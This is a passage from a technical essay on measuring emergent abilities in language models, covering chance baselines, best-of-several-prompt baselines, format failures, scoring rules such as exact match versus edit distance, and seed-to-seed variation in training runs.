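The threshold falls as the number of questions grows. The last column below gives the probability that a model reaches the threshold if its true accuracy, meaning its average over an unlimited number of similar questions, is 60%.

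| Two-option questions | Standard error of a guesser (points) | Right answers needed | A 60% model passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11.2 | 15 (75%) | 13% of the time |
| 32 | 8.8 | 22 (69%) | 20% |
| 100 | 5.0 | 59 (59%) | 62% |
| 200 | 3.5 | 113 (56.5%) | 86% |
| 500 | 2.2 | 269 (53.8%) | over 99% |

Neuroscientists met the same problem when they tried to read mental states from brain signals. Combrisson and Jerbi (2015), in *Exceeding chance level by chance*, trained classifiers to sort pure noise into two groups. With small samples, the classifiers sometimes got 70% or more right. They published a look-up table of thresholds for two, four and eight options. A score must exceed the threshold, which is 58% for 100 two-option questions, so a model needs at least 59 right answers.

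Any fixed threshold also separates results that are nearly the same. On the 114 questions of *CamSpokenNLI*, a run needs at least 47 right answers to pass the 5% test. In one condition, three runs that differed only in their random seed got 46, 50 and 47 right. By this rule, only the last two did better than guessing, but such small differences are little reason to think that the runs differed in ability.

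The binomial test guards against mistaking luck for ability, so it suits the claim that the large model is above chance. Selectors of jump tasks also need to show that the small models are *not* above chance, and failing the test does not show this. A model with a true accuracy of 60% fails the test four times out of five on 32 questions. If a selector counts every failure as near random, tasks with fewer questions qualify as flat more easily, and the suite fills up with them.

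For the small models, it makes more sense to ask how high their true accuracy could be, given their scores. A model that gets exactly 16 of 32 two-option questions right could still have a true accuracy of up to about 65% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). With 250 right out of 500, the limit drops to about 54%. It takes nearly 300 questions to show that a model that scores exactly 50% has a true accuracy below 55%.

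All these figures assume that the questions are independent and that luck works like a coin toss. Buran and Čadek report in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that repeated evaluations often vary more than these assumptions imply, especially when models act as agents, so the binomial thresholds are best treated as minimums.

### The best of several prompts

A model's score can change a lot with the wording of the prompt or the choice of solved examples, so evaluators often try several prompts and report the best score. The more prompts they try, the higher the best score is likely to be by luck alone. On 100 two-option questions, one random guesser averages 50%, but the best of ten averages 57.5%. Yauney and Mimno call this higher figure the maximum random baseline and propose using it whenever a reported score is the best of several.

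If $F(r-1)$ is the probability that one guesser gets fewer than $r$ questions right, the probability that the best of $t$ independent guessers gets at least $r$ is

$$1 - F(r-1)^t$$

A single guesser gets 59 or more right out of 100 only 4.4% of the time, but the best of ten does so 36% of the time. To keep that chance below 5%, the threshold has to rise from 59 to 64. More questions also reduce it. With 1,000 questions, it would take more than 10,000 guessers for the best score to average 57.5%.

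Yauney and Mimno tested six models of about 7 billion parameters on 16 tasks from a smaller version of BIG-bench. They compressed the models to make the tasks harder, and tried up to 200 sets of solved examples per task. Of 288 best scores, 255 beat the ordinary baseline, but 56 of those (22%) did not beat the maximum random baseline. Twelve of the 56 were among the 18 results on language identification, a task that is also in BBES. On tasks like these, someone who relied on the ordinary baseline would mistake the effect of trying many sets of examples for ability.

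The problem was smaller in published results that Yauney and Mimno re-examined. They looked at scores from the best of ten prompts on BIG-Bench Hard tasks, and only 5 of the 152 that beat the ordinary baseline failed to beat the higher one. Those models mostly did well, and ten prompts is a small number to choose from. The higher baseline matters most for weak models on tasks with few examples, and these usually make up the flat part of a jump task's curve.

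They also checked whether the winning prompts still beat guessing on questions held back from the search, and 73% did. The ordinary baseline predicted this correctly 82% of the time and the higher one 79%. But the ordinary baseline was right that often because nearly every winning prompt scored above it, so it also produced many false alarms. A score above the higher baseline was a more reliable sign of real ability.

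The higher baseline rests on the assumption that guesses under different prompts are independent. A real model tends to repeat some of its answers across prompts, so choosing the best prompt raises its score less by luck, and the baseline is probably a little too strict. Evaluators can avoid the issue by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and scoring it on another, where the ordinary baseline applies. They can also report the average over all prompts, which stays at chance for a model that is guessing.

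Researchers should put the same effort into choosing prompts for every model size. If they try one prompt on the small models and search through 50 for the largest, the search alone can produce a small jump. Readers often can't check whether this happened. In a random sample of 20 conference papers from 2023 on few-shot prompting and related methods, Yauney and Mimno found three that reported the best of several prompts, and only one of those gave the number of attempts.

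Testing more tasks also makes it more likely that at least one will pass by chance. If a model guesses on all of 200 tasks, up to ten will pass a test at the 5% significance level on average. The usual remedy is a stricter threshold. The HD-EEG study, which ran 14 tests on 300 trials each, raised its threshold from 167 correct trials to 175.

### Scores below chance

Models sometimes score well below chance, usually because they fail to answer in the required format. A model that writes out its answer may name an option that doesn't exist or keep writing until it reaches the length limit, and the scoring program marks both as wrong. If a model gives valid answers to 60% of four-option questions and guesses on those, it scores about 15%. A larger model that also guesses but always gives a valid answer scores about 25%. The 10-point rise comes entirely from following the format more often.

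Format failure can also hide ability. A model that knows 60% of the answers but puts only 40% of them in the right form scores 24%, about the same as guessing on a four-option test. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* describes such a case on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The evaluation cut off a model's answer at a colon, which penalised wordy models. Some models that had scored zero on GSM8K did quite well on a harder set of competition problems with a different format. A scaling curve that included such models would have a flat part caused by the cutoff.

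*The Depth Ceiling* shows that a model can learn the format of an answer before it learns to do the task. It trained small models on maps with $k$ branches leading out from a centre, and the model had to name the first stop on the way to a given destination. It could name any stop, including ones that weren't next to the centre. In most cases, accuracy first rose to $1/k$ as the model learned which stops were possible first steps, then either stayed there or jumped to nearly 100%. On a two-branch map with a destination seven steps away, one model got every answer wrong, for a corrected score of −1. Picking a branch at random would have got half the answers right, so the model had probably not even learned to name a possible first step.

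The lowest possible corrected score is $-1/(k-1)$, or −0.33 with four options. A score near that limit on a written test strongly suggests that the selector should read some of the answers before calling the model incapable.

Below-chance scores can also come from a consistent mistake. *Second Language Acquisition of Neural Language Models* (2023) discusses tests in which a model has to prefer a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one. On some kinds of sentence, models follow the wrong rule and score near zero. A rise from there to 50% is a real change, even though the higher score looks like guessing. The study's own models sometimes scored 0% on one group of sentences and 100% on another, which averages out to an apparently random 50%. Reporting a score for each subtask would show this pattern.

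Evaluators can separate format from ability in several ways. They can compare the probabilities a model assigns to the listed options, so that every model gives a valid answer. They can also publish the share of unreadable answers, as *SyntaxBench* does. *EQ-Bench* (2023), a test of emotional intelligence, averages only the answers its program can read, and fails any model with fewer than 50 readable answers out of 60. Leaving out unreadable answers can inflate a model's score if the model fails to follow the format mainly on the hardest questions.

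Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared several implementations of MMLU and found that they gave widely different scores and even changed the ranking of the models. A baseline is therefore specific to both the task and the scoring method, and the method has to stay the same for every model on the curve.

### Averaging tasks with different baselines

*PoETa v2* (2025), a suite of tasks in Portuguese, gives a simple example of the problem with averaging raw scores across tasks. A guesser gets 25% on a four-option task and about 0% on an open-ended one, for an average of about 12.5%, which is hard to interpret without knowing the mix of tasks. Correcting each score for chance gives the guesser about 0 on both.

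Correcting scores for guessing changes how much each task counts. An extra raw point is worth 2 corrected points on a two-option task, 1.33 on a four-option task and 1 on a free-form task. The correction can also change which tasks rank as hardest. By raw scores, the two hardest tests on the Open LLM Leaderboard were competition mathematics and MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question. After correction, they were competition mathematics and GPQA, a set of expert-level questions on which most models barely beat guessing.

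Correcting for chance can reverse a ranking, but in Hugging Face's example it does so only if the evaluator also counts scores below chance as zero. Model A scores 0 on a free-form test and 52 on a two-option test, while model B scores 10 and 40. The raw averages are 26 and 25, so A leads. The formula turns A's 52 into 4 and B's 40 into −20, so A still leads, with an average of 2 to B's −5. Counting the −20 as zero raises B's average to 5, which puts B ahead.

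Setting below-chance scores to zero is common. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) does it, and *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) compares it with other options. It stops a format failure on one task from dragging down the whole average, but it also raises scores that are low by chance without lowering those that are high by chance. On a 32-question task with two options per question, a guesser's corrected score then averages 7 points instead of 0. Averaging over many tasks doesn't remove this error, because it is always upward.Zeroing also hides scores well below chance, which are the ones a selector most needs to investigate.

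Qian and colleagues also tried rescaling each task by the average and spread of models' scores on it. This puts tasks on a common scale, but zero then marks the average model score instead of random guessing, so the rescaled scores can't be used to tell whether a curve starts at chance. Tay and colleagues plotted normalised scores for the BBES tasks, with zero at roughly random performance, but averaged the raw scores.

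### Writing the rule down

Before looking at any curves, the people choosing tasks should write down the baseline for each task, the statistical test, the number of questions and the resulting threshold, stated as a number of correct answers. They should also specify the number of prompts and how to treat unreadable answers.

Suppose every task has 200 four-option questions, and the selector uses one prompt chosen in advance. The baseline is 25%, and the selector decides that a true accuracy below 35% is close enough to guessing. A model counts as near random if it gets 58 or fewer right (29%), because a model with a true accuracy of 35% would score that low less than 5% of the time. It counts as clearly above chance if it gets 82 or more right (41%), because the same 35% model would score that high less than 5% of the time. Scores in between are undecided, and the selector needs more questions.

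A model guessing at random would score in the near-random range about 92% of the time. On a task with 32 questions, the same rule would require 6 or fewer right answers, which a guessing model would get about 28% of the time. Most tasks of that size would stay undecided even if the small models were purely guessing.

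## How scoring rules and small test sets flatten a curve

Even a careful threshold for near-random scores doesn't show why a score is low. Many tasks give credit only for a completely correct answer, so a model can improve for a long time while its score stays near zero. A small test set can also miss the few questions the model would answer correctly. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that these effects could account for many reported jumps, even if the models improve smoothly.

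### From a smooth loss to a sudden score

The argument starts with the loss on a single token of the answer. Suppose it falls as a power law when the number of parameters $N$ grows, where $c$ and $a$ are positive constants:

$$\ell(N) = \left(\frac{c}{N}\right)^{a}$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability $p$ that the model gives to the right token, so $p = e^{-\ell(N)}$. This probability also rises smoothly.

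Now suppose the answer is $L$ tokens long and the scoring rule is exact match. If the model has the same chance of getting each token right, and a mistake on one token doesn't affect the others, the expected score is

$$\text{exact match} \approx p^{L}$$

A model that gets each token right 50% of the time gets a five-token answer entirely right only 3% of the time. This rises to 17% when the model gets each token right 70% of the time, and to 59% at 90%.

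| Chance of getting each token right | Whole answer right, 5 tokens | Whole answer right, 10 tokens | Wrong tokens per 5-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.24% | 0.0006% | 3.5 |
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 3% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 0.5 |

Per-token accuracy rises by 20 points with each row, while the exact-match score for five tokens rises by 3 points, then 14, then 42. The last column falls by one token per row. It approximates the token edit distance, which is the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the model's answer.

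Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the tokens are not independent. A model that has learned to carry digits will tend to get a whole sum right, and one that hasn't will tend to make several mistakes at once. When mistakes cluster like this, exact match is higher than $p^L$, so the formula exaggerates how much the scoring rule bends the curve. If the tokens were always all right or all wrong together, exact match would equal $p$ and the scoring rule would add no bend.

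The assumption that the loss falls smoothly matters more. Schaeffer and colleagues support it with scaling laws like the one Kaplan and colleagues found, but a smooth average loss can hide a sudden change on one task, as with three-digit addition. Researchers therefore have to check whether the loss is smooth on the answers to each particular task.

### Rare successes on short tests

A test can't show a difference smaller than one question. With 50 questions, scores move in steps of 2 points, so a model with a true accuracy of 3% can't score 3%. It will get none right about one time in five ($0.97^{50}$). With 500 questions, the chance of scoring zero is less than one in a million.

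Detecting a lower accuracy takes a much longer test. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one right answer, an evaluator needs 99 questions if the true accuracy is 3%, but about 1,230 if it is 0.24%. A score of 0 out of 50 is compatible with a true accuracy of almost 6%. A flat line at zero on a short test is therefore little help in judging whether the smaller models were improving.

The formula alone bends the curve but doesn't make it jump. In the table, the five-token score passes through 17% on its way from 3% to 59%, so a family with a model at that point would show a fairly gradual climb. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore add a third cause, the small number of large models that developers train. The four GPT-3 models they could query had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest is 26 times the size of the one before it, while the earlier steps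 are factors of about 4 and 5, so the widest gap falls just where the scores climb.

### Three tests of the argument

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the GPT-3 family on two arithmetic tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. Under exact match, scores jumped when the answer had four or five digits. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, and the improvement looked gradual. When they generated more test questions and went back to exact match, even the smallest model scored above zero. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as $p^L$ predicts.

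The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) disputes how much this shows. It points out that the edit-distance curves are irregular in places, and that the plots with more test data switch to a logarithmic vertical axis, on which a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% looks modest. The survey also questions whether edit distance measures arithmetic at all. If a model answers 2724 for 4237 + 5487, it is one token away from the right answer, 9724, but off by 7,000.

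The objection about the axis is fair, since the exact-match scores still rise sharply between the two largest models. But the extra questions showed that the smaller models' scores were low rather than zero, which undermines the claim that these models lacked the ability altogether.

The second test used published BIG-bench results. Schaeffer and colleagues reasoned that if jumps came from the models, they should appear under any reasonable scoring rule. Using the breakthroughness formula, they found possible jumps under at most 5 of 39 scoring rules. In the labels that Wei had assigned by hand, jumps appeared under only four rules. Two of these, exact match and multiple-choice grade (ordinary multiple-choice accuracy), accounted for more than 92% of the cases.

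These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. According to the survey, a result counted as a jump only if the formula gave a value above 100. The invented scores of 25, 26, 24, 27 and 70% discussed earlier give only 18, so this cut-off would miss an obvious jump. The 92% also depends on how many tasks use the two rules. Many of the other 37 rules have names like "gender_minority_bias_score" and probably apply to only a few tasks, so most jumps would likely fall under the two common rules even if the rules had no effect.

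Schaeffer and colleagues avoided that problem by taking tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice grade had jumped and rescoring the same tasks with the Brier score. For a question with two options, this is the squared difference between 1 and the probability the model gives to the right option, so it registers small changes in that probability. The jumps disappeared, though according to the survey this happened on only three tasks.

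For the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues created jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. One family of small networks compressed and rebuilt photographs, and its average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted only the images whose error was below a fixed cut-off, the score jumped. They got a similar result with networks that classify handwritten characters when they gave credit only if a network got several characters in a row right. These experiments show that a scoring rule alone can produce a jump, but not how often this happened in language models.

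Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that language models never have emergent abilities. They also couldn't query PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, which were private, so their experiments didn't cover the PaLM curves behind BBES.

### What Wei and colleagues had already found

The idea that scoring rules might hide progress dates to at least 2022, when Wei and colleagues looked at six BIG-bench tasks on which LaMDA's scores jumped. Three required written answers and three were multiple choice. On all six, the cross-entropy loss on the right answers improved with size even among the smaller models, whose ordinary scores stayed near random.

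They still didn't think this explained the jumps. On the three written tasks, the loss curve itself had an "elbow" at the scale where the score jumped. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a later reply to the critics, Wei singles out transliteration from the phonetic alphabet, where the loss has a large kink. The $p^L$ argument assumes a smooth loss, so it can't fully account for that task.

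Wei and colleagues also plotted three written tasks under every scoring rule that BIG-bench provided for them, including several that give partial credit. Scores jumped under every rule. The researchers left out word unscrambling because partial credit for whole words makes no sense for that task.

Schaeffer and colleagues answered that scores under some partial-credit rules can also change abruptly. BLEU, for example, compares runs of one to four words in the model's answer with those in a reference text, then multiplies the results and takes a root. The score is zero if no four-word run matches, so even a perfect three-word answer scores zero. In the researchers' simulations, BLEU and another rule, ROUGE-L-Sum, fell sharply when the error rate per token rose slightly.

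This weakens the evidence from the multi-metric plots but doesn't eliminate it. The simulations don't cover BLEURT, another partial-credit rule under which scores jumped. They also don't explain the kink in the transliteration loss, which involves no scoring rule of this kind. Other researchers have since reported jumps that remain under continuous scoring, for example in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). The recent review *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all.

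### Why multiple-choice scores stay hard to predict

A multiple-choice question only requires the model to rank the options, so the $p^L$ formula doesn't apply. The abrupt jump comes from a threshold instead, as in this invented example of one question put to four models.

| Model | Probability of the right option | Probability of the strongest wrong option | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 5% | 10% | 0 |
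| Second | 10% | 18% | 0 |
| Third | 20% | 25% | 0 |
| Largest | 40% | 30% | 1 |

The probability of the right option doubles at every step, so its last value was predictable. But the score also depends on the wrong option. If the wrong option's probability had reached 45% in the largest model, that model would have scored 0 too. When the scores on many questions change from 0 to 1 at about the same model size, accuracy on the whole test jumps.

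Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured how much this matters, using five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how closely a model's result followed its training compute, and they repeated this at each stage of the scoring:

1. They began with the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right option, out of everything it could have written. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, about 90% of the questions had a correlation with compute above 0.75.
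2. They divided that probability by the total for all the listed options. Now only about 40% of the questions had a correlation that high.
3. They turned the result into a Brier score, which made little difference, or into accuracy, which lowered the correlations further.

Most of the damage therefore happens when the wrong options enter the calculation, before anyone applies a threshold. For a given probability of the right option, the probability of the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude. Averaging over many questions doesn't cancel this variation. Moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the score only if one of them is likely enough to compete with the right answer.

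This qualifies the 2023 result on LaMDA. Using the Brier score can remove a jump from a plot, but it doesn't restore the close link with compute that a reliable forecast needs. The earlier analysis by Wei and colleagues fits the same explanation. On their three multiple-choice tasks, the average log-probabilities of the right and wrong options moved together across the smaller models and separated at the scale where accuracy rose.

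A flat average can also hide opposite trends. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models on MMLU and sorted its 14,042 questions into ten groups by difficulty. On the hardest questions, performance got worse with scale before it got better. On the easiest questions, it improved, dipped and then improved again. At scales below the jump, the two trends roughly cancelled out.

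One of Wu and Lo's hard questions asks where heat *doesn't* flow from, according to the second law of thermodynamics. On average, the smaller models gave the right option the lowest probability of the four. One of the two options they favoured would have been right without the "doesn't". Wu and Lo suggest that models first learn to answer the simpler question and only later take account of the negation. If so, models' answers change a good deal along the flat part of the MMLU curve, and some of them get worse.

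### Measuring exact answers more finely

In his reply to the critics, Wei accepted that a smooth substitute for exact match would be very valuable if it could predict when the exact-match score would jump, but at the time he had seen no substantial evidence that it could. The loss curves he and his colleagues had plotted improved steadily but didn't show where the jump would come.

One option is to keep exact match but measure it more precisely. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, let a model attempt each question repeatedly, up to 100,000 times, until it succeeded. If the first success came on attempt 2,000, they estimated the success rate at 1 in 2,000. This let them measure success rates of around 0.001%, which an ordinary test would record as zero.

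At such low success rates, lucky answers can affect the results. One of their tasks was to name a film from a row of emojis, and they removed titles that were common words, such as "It", because a model might produce them by accident. The method doesn't work for multiple-choice questions, because random guessing soon gives the right answer.

They trained models of 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and used them to predict the results of a 2.4-billion-parameter model. Their best prediction was on a set of programming problems, where they predicted a success rate of 5.987% and the actual rate was 5.990%. On the film task, they used the same method and predicted 0.31%, against an actual 0.26%. The largest model was also only 1.6 times the size of the next one down, whereas each larger PaLM model is eight or nine times the size of the one below it.

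Most of the curves Hu and colleagues measured on these tasks followed the formula from the exact-match argument, with a power-law loss. But on five of eight tasks that asked models to pick up unusual patterns from examples, success rates rose faster than the formula allows. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded, so the data were incomplete. Hu and colleagues proved that needing several steps can't explain the acceleration. If each step follows the formula separately, the hardest step eventually limits success on the whole answer, so growth slows. The eight tasks had only 20 test questions each, but the results are a reason to doubt that long answers explain every steep curve.

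Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, looked for a smooth quantity that tracks success on mathematics problems, and used the probability that a model gives to a written reference solution. The relation between this probability and the success rate stayed stable even when they fitted it only to models with about a hundred-thousandth of the largest model's training compute. A relation based on compute alone became stable only when they used models within about a factor of 100 of the largest model's compute. But the two relations forecast the largest model's performance about equally well, and to use the first before training a model, a forecaster would have to predict the probability that the model will give to the reference solutions.

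Some evidence of the kind Wei asked for now exists, mostly from tasks with written answers and models far smaller than PaLM 540B. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports smooth substitutes specific to each task. It also describes a simple law that predicts accuracy directly from compute, but only on tasks where models already score above chance. That condition excludes the flat part of a jump task's curve, where a forecast would be most useful. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes that well-chosen metrics can reduce irregular scaling but not eliminate it.

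### Whether the jump matters to a user

If a jump is an artefact of scoring, nothing unusual happened inside the model at that size, because the model had been improving all along. The jump may still matter to someone using the model.

Wei gives the example of asking a chatbot for 15 + 23. The user wants 38, and 37 is no more useful than a wildly wrong answer. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jump increases gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises steeply. The post adds that much real work, such as a long chain of reasoning, has many steps that must all succeed. We may not know how to divide a task into predictable steps until we have solved it, so knowing that each step improves smoothly may not help much in forecasting performance on the whole task.

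A low score can understate how useful a model is, depending on how it is used. A translation with one wrong word may still be usable, so exact-match scoring would understate its value. A low success rate can also be useful if the user can check answers easily. A model that solves a programming problem 3% of the time has a 95% chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts. If the user can test each attempt automatically, the model becomes useful well before its single-attempt score rises sharply.

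Exact match is therefore a sensible way to score arithmetic, and a model that scores 59% is far more useful than one that scores 3%. But the jump between them is poor evidence that the larger model acquired a new ability at that size.

### What a curve-based rule selects

Selecting tasks by the shape of their curves also selects for features of the test. Suppose a family has three models that get 30, 50 and 90% of tokens right on each of three tasks. On a task with one-token answers, they score 30, 50 and 90%, so a rule that selects for jumps would exclude it. If every token must be correct, they score 0.24, 3 and 59% on a task with five-token answers, and 0.0006, 0.1 and 35% on one with ten-token answers. Both would probably qualify. The models improved equally on all three tasks, so the rule has separated them by answer length.

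Short tests add to the bias. The middle model, whose true accuracy is 3%, will score zero on about a fifth of 50-question tests, which makes the curve look flatter. Multiple-choice tasks can instead look flat and then jump because of their scoring threshold, if many answers change from wrong to right between the same two models.

Tay and colleagues selected tasks for BBES using only PaLM's scores, so their criterion doesn't exclude such tasks. They had access to PaLM and could have checked the candidates under a second scoring rule, but outsiders could not. Some later suites reduce the problem by scoring the probability of the right answer directly, for example in bits per byte.

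Scoring rules and small test sets affect any improvement a suite is meant to measure. If extra training raises a model's accuracy per token from 70% to 80%, its score on five-token answers rises from 17% to 33%. If the training raises a weaker model's accuracy from 30% to 40%, the score rises from 0.24% to 1%, and on a test of 50 questions the model will still score zero more often than not.

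## Whether a jump belongs to the task, the run or the model family

Scoring rules can change the shape of a curve, and so can chance in training. Two models of the same size, trained and scored in the same way, sometimes get very different results because the random seed sets a model's initial parameters and the order of its training data. Most published curves have only one training run per size, so a jump may come from the task, from chance in a particular run, or from the way one developer builds its models.

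### Runs that succeed and runs that fail

Zhao and colleagues measured this luck with their counting experiment and a similar one on addition. In the counting task, a model sees two numbers and writes out every number from the first to the second. Training sequences had up to 30 numbers, and test sequences had 60. In the addition task, training examples had up to 35 digits, and test examples had 40. Both tasks test whether a model has learned a procedure that still works on longer problems. They trained models with 200 seeds at each size for addition and slightly more for counting, and varied the size by changing either the number of layers or their width.

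At many sizes, the addition models split into two clusters, one that mostly failed on the longer sums and one that did well. The most common score rose sharply at a certain size, as on a typical jump task. But the share of runs scoring above 20% rose gradually, and so did the average score of those runs, apart from a sudden change between two and three layers. Larger models were more likely to learn the procedure, and around the jump some runs had learned it while others of the same size had not.

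A curve with one run per size therefore depends partly on luck. Using the same seed number at every size doesn't help, because the same number gives unrelated starting parameters in models of different sizes.

Suppose a model family has three sizes, and a training run succeeds with a probability of 10% at the smallest, 40% at the middle and 90% at the largest. Successful runs score 80 and failed runs score 0. Averaged over many runs, the scores are 8, 32 and 72, which is a fairly gradual rise. A developer who trains one model per size will see only scores of 0 or 80, so any rise from one size to the next will be a jump of 80 points.

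| Scores at the three sizes | What the curve looks like | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 80 | A jump at the largest size | 49% |
| 0, 80, 80 | A jump at the middle size | 32% |
| 0, 0, 0 | Flat | 5% |
| Any other pattern | High from the start, or falling somewhere | 14% |

Two developers using the same recipe could easily disagree about the model size at which the ability emerged. A curve with only one run per size can also look steady. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, this happened when the runs at successive sizes all came from the same cluster and that cluster's typical score rose with size.

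One failed run is very weak evidence that models of that size can't do a task. By the usual 5% standard, it is compatible with a success rate of up to 95%. If ten runs out of ten fail, the success rate could still be as high as 26%.

Size still sets a lower limit. On the counting task, single-layer models never handled the long sequences, however wide they were, although they were nearly perfect at the lengths they had trained on. On addition, successful runs first appeared quite abruptly, for example when the models reached three layers. Zhao and colleagues take the size at which this happened as the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs did not succeed until the models were larger, so a developer with one run per size would probably overestimate the minimum.

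Chance differences between runs can even make the average score fall as models grow. As the counting models got wider, their average score dropped before it rose again. The average of the runs that scored above 50% kept improving throughout, so the dip came from a smaller share of runs reaching that score.

### Clusters in the loss

These scores used exact match, which might have created the clusters by exaggerating small differences between runs. To check, Zhao and colleagues took the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer and averaged it over the test. This measure has no pass/fail threshold, and it suits a task in which one wrong token makes the whole answer wrong. The addition runs still formed clusters. On counting, the failed runs were more spread out, but they still formed a separate peak in the setting where accuracy had split most clearly.

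Runs of the same size fall into two groups by loss, which counts against the view that jumps come only from the choice of metric. The result also counts against the idea that an ability switches on at a fixed size, because the probability of success changes gradually with size.

The researchers then tested larger models on MMLU. Because pretraining a language model 80 times is expensive, they took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and trained the whole model further on mixtures of news text and MMLU training questions. They repeated this with up to 80 different resets for each mixture.

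When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies of the smaller model scored close to zero because they didn't answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10%, one cluster of copies stayed near zero while another scored at least 25%, which is chance. When the MMLU share was above 20%, all 80 copies scored around chance or better. In the 10% mixture, the distribution of loss on MMLU answers across copies also had more than one peak, which was very unlikely to be an accident ($p < 0.001$). The distribution of ordinary training loss had a single smooth peak, so the clusters didn't simply reflect some runs going badly overall.

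The 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently reached chance or better on the 10% mixture. Either its size or its additional passes over the data could explain this, since it made five passes and the smaller model made only two. The experiment also can't show how much 80 separate pretraining runs would differ, because all the copies started with most of the same pretrained parameters. The gap between the clusters comes largely from following the answer format, which is a less interesting ability than knowing the answers.

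A third experiment avoids the shared starting point. Zhao and colleagues trained small models from scratch, with 80 seeds per setting, to turn English statements into questions. To turn "The dog who can't swim can run" into a question, a model should move the main verb's "can" to the front. A model that moves the first auxiliary verb instead gets "Can't the dog who swim can run?" The training questions fitted both rules, and the test used only sentences for which the rules give different questions. A model scores about 100% if it learned the grammatical rule and about 0% if it learned the simpler one.

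The training data also included sentences for the model to copy, some with a structure that favours the grammatical rule. When these made up 10% of the copying examples, the average score rose from near zero to about 80%, but individual runs scored either 0% or 80–100%. When they made up 90%, three-layer models clustered around 70%, while most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%. Someone who trained only one model of each size could have got a six-layer model that scored 0% and concluded that more layers made the task impossible.

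### The moment an ability arrives

Ordinary language models show similar variation. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (June 2026) examines Pythia, a family of openly available models, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. In one test, a model is given a string of digits, then the same string without its last digit, and has to supply the missing digit. Some seeds at the smaller sizes never learned to do this, but all ten did at 160 million and 410 million parameters.

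Checkpoints saved during training show when each model learned the task. The probability of the correct digit stayed very low for a long time, then rose sharply between two consecutive checkpoints, usually 1,000 training steps apart. This probability is continuous, so no scoring threshold caused the rise.

The timing helps explain why the success rate rises gradually with size. Training stops after a fixed number of steps, and larger models tend to learn the ability sooner, so more of them learn it before training ends.

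The study traces the sudden change to attention, the mechanism by which a model uses earlier tokens to predict the next one. A model has many attention heads, each with its own pattern of which tokens to use. To copy the last digit, the model needs some heads that track the previous token and others that find the matching place in the first string. These patterns are sparse, meaning they pick out a few tokens among many.

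The researchers took the attention patterns of 16 heads from the first checkpoint that could do a task and inserted them into the checkpoint just before it. This recovered most of the missing performance, so the earlier checkpoint already had most of what it needed apart from the right attention patterns.

Researchers used artificial tasks to vary how hard a pattern was to find. In one task, each digit of the answer depended on the digits at fixed positions in a string of 0s and 1s. With 16 digits and three relevant positions for each answer digit, small models learned the task in sudden steps. With 32 digits, they usually made no progress in 10,000 steps unless each answer digit depended on a single position or on all of them. When the researchers nudged the models' attention towards the right positions in 16-digit strings, the models learned smoothly and almost immediately, even with eight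 relevant positions.

The Pythia results cover only elementary abilities in models with fewer than a billion parameters, and the main tests use a single example per task. The models learned different examples of the same task at different times, so a score averaged over hundreds of questions should climb more gradually than the probability on a single question.

On ordinary benchmarks, the random seed affects scores much less. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten seeds at each of the same five sizes on eight standard tests. Accuracy was largely consistent between seeds, except in two of the 50 runs, both at 410 million parameters, whose training loss had spiked suddenly. But the models often reached similar scores with different answers. By the end of training, Cohen's kappa between runs was only about 0.5, where 1 would mean identical answers.

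These results are consistent with the others. Larger models did better on four of the eight tests, where every size beat chance, and every size was guessing on the other four. None of the tests seems to have been in the middle of a jump, which is where Zhao and colleagues found the clusters. Someone who selects tasks for their jumps is therefore likely to pick the ones on which a single run is least reliable.

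Earlier projects with repeated runs used much less compute than the largest models behind those curves. The largest project that van der Wal and colleagues describe consisted of ten models with 7 billion parameters, each trained on 210 billion tokens. By the usual estimate, training all ten took about a thirtieth of the compute used for PaLM 540B.

Even with many seeds, poor training settings could hold the small models back. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues tried random combinations of settings such as the learning rate. Only 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. If a developer tries the same small number of combinations at every size, the smallest models are more likely to fall short of their best performance, which would exaggerate the rise between small and large models.

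### The same task in different families

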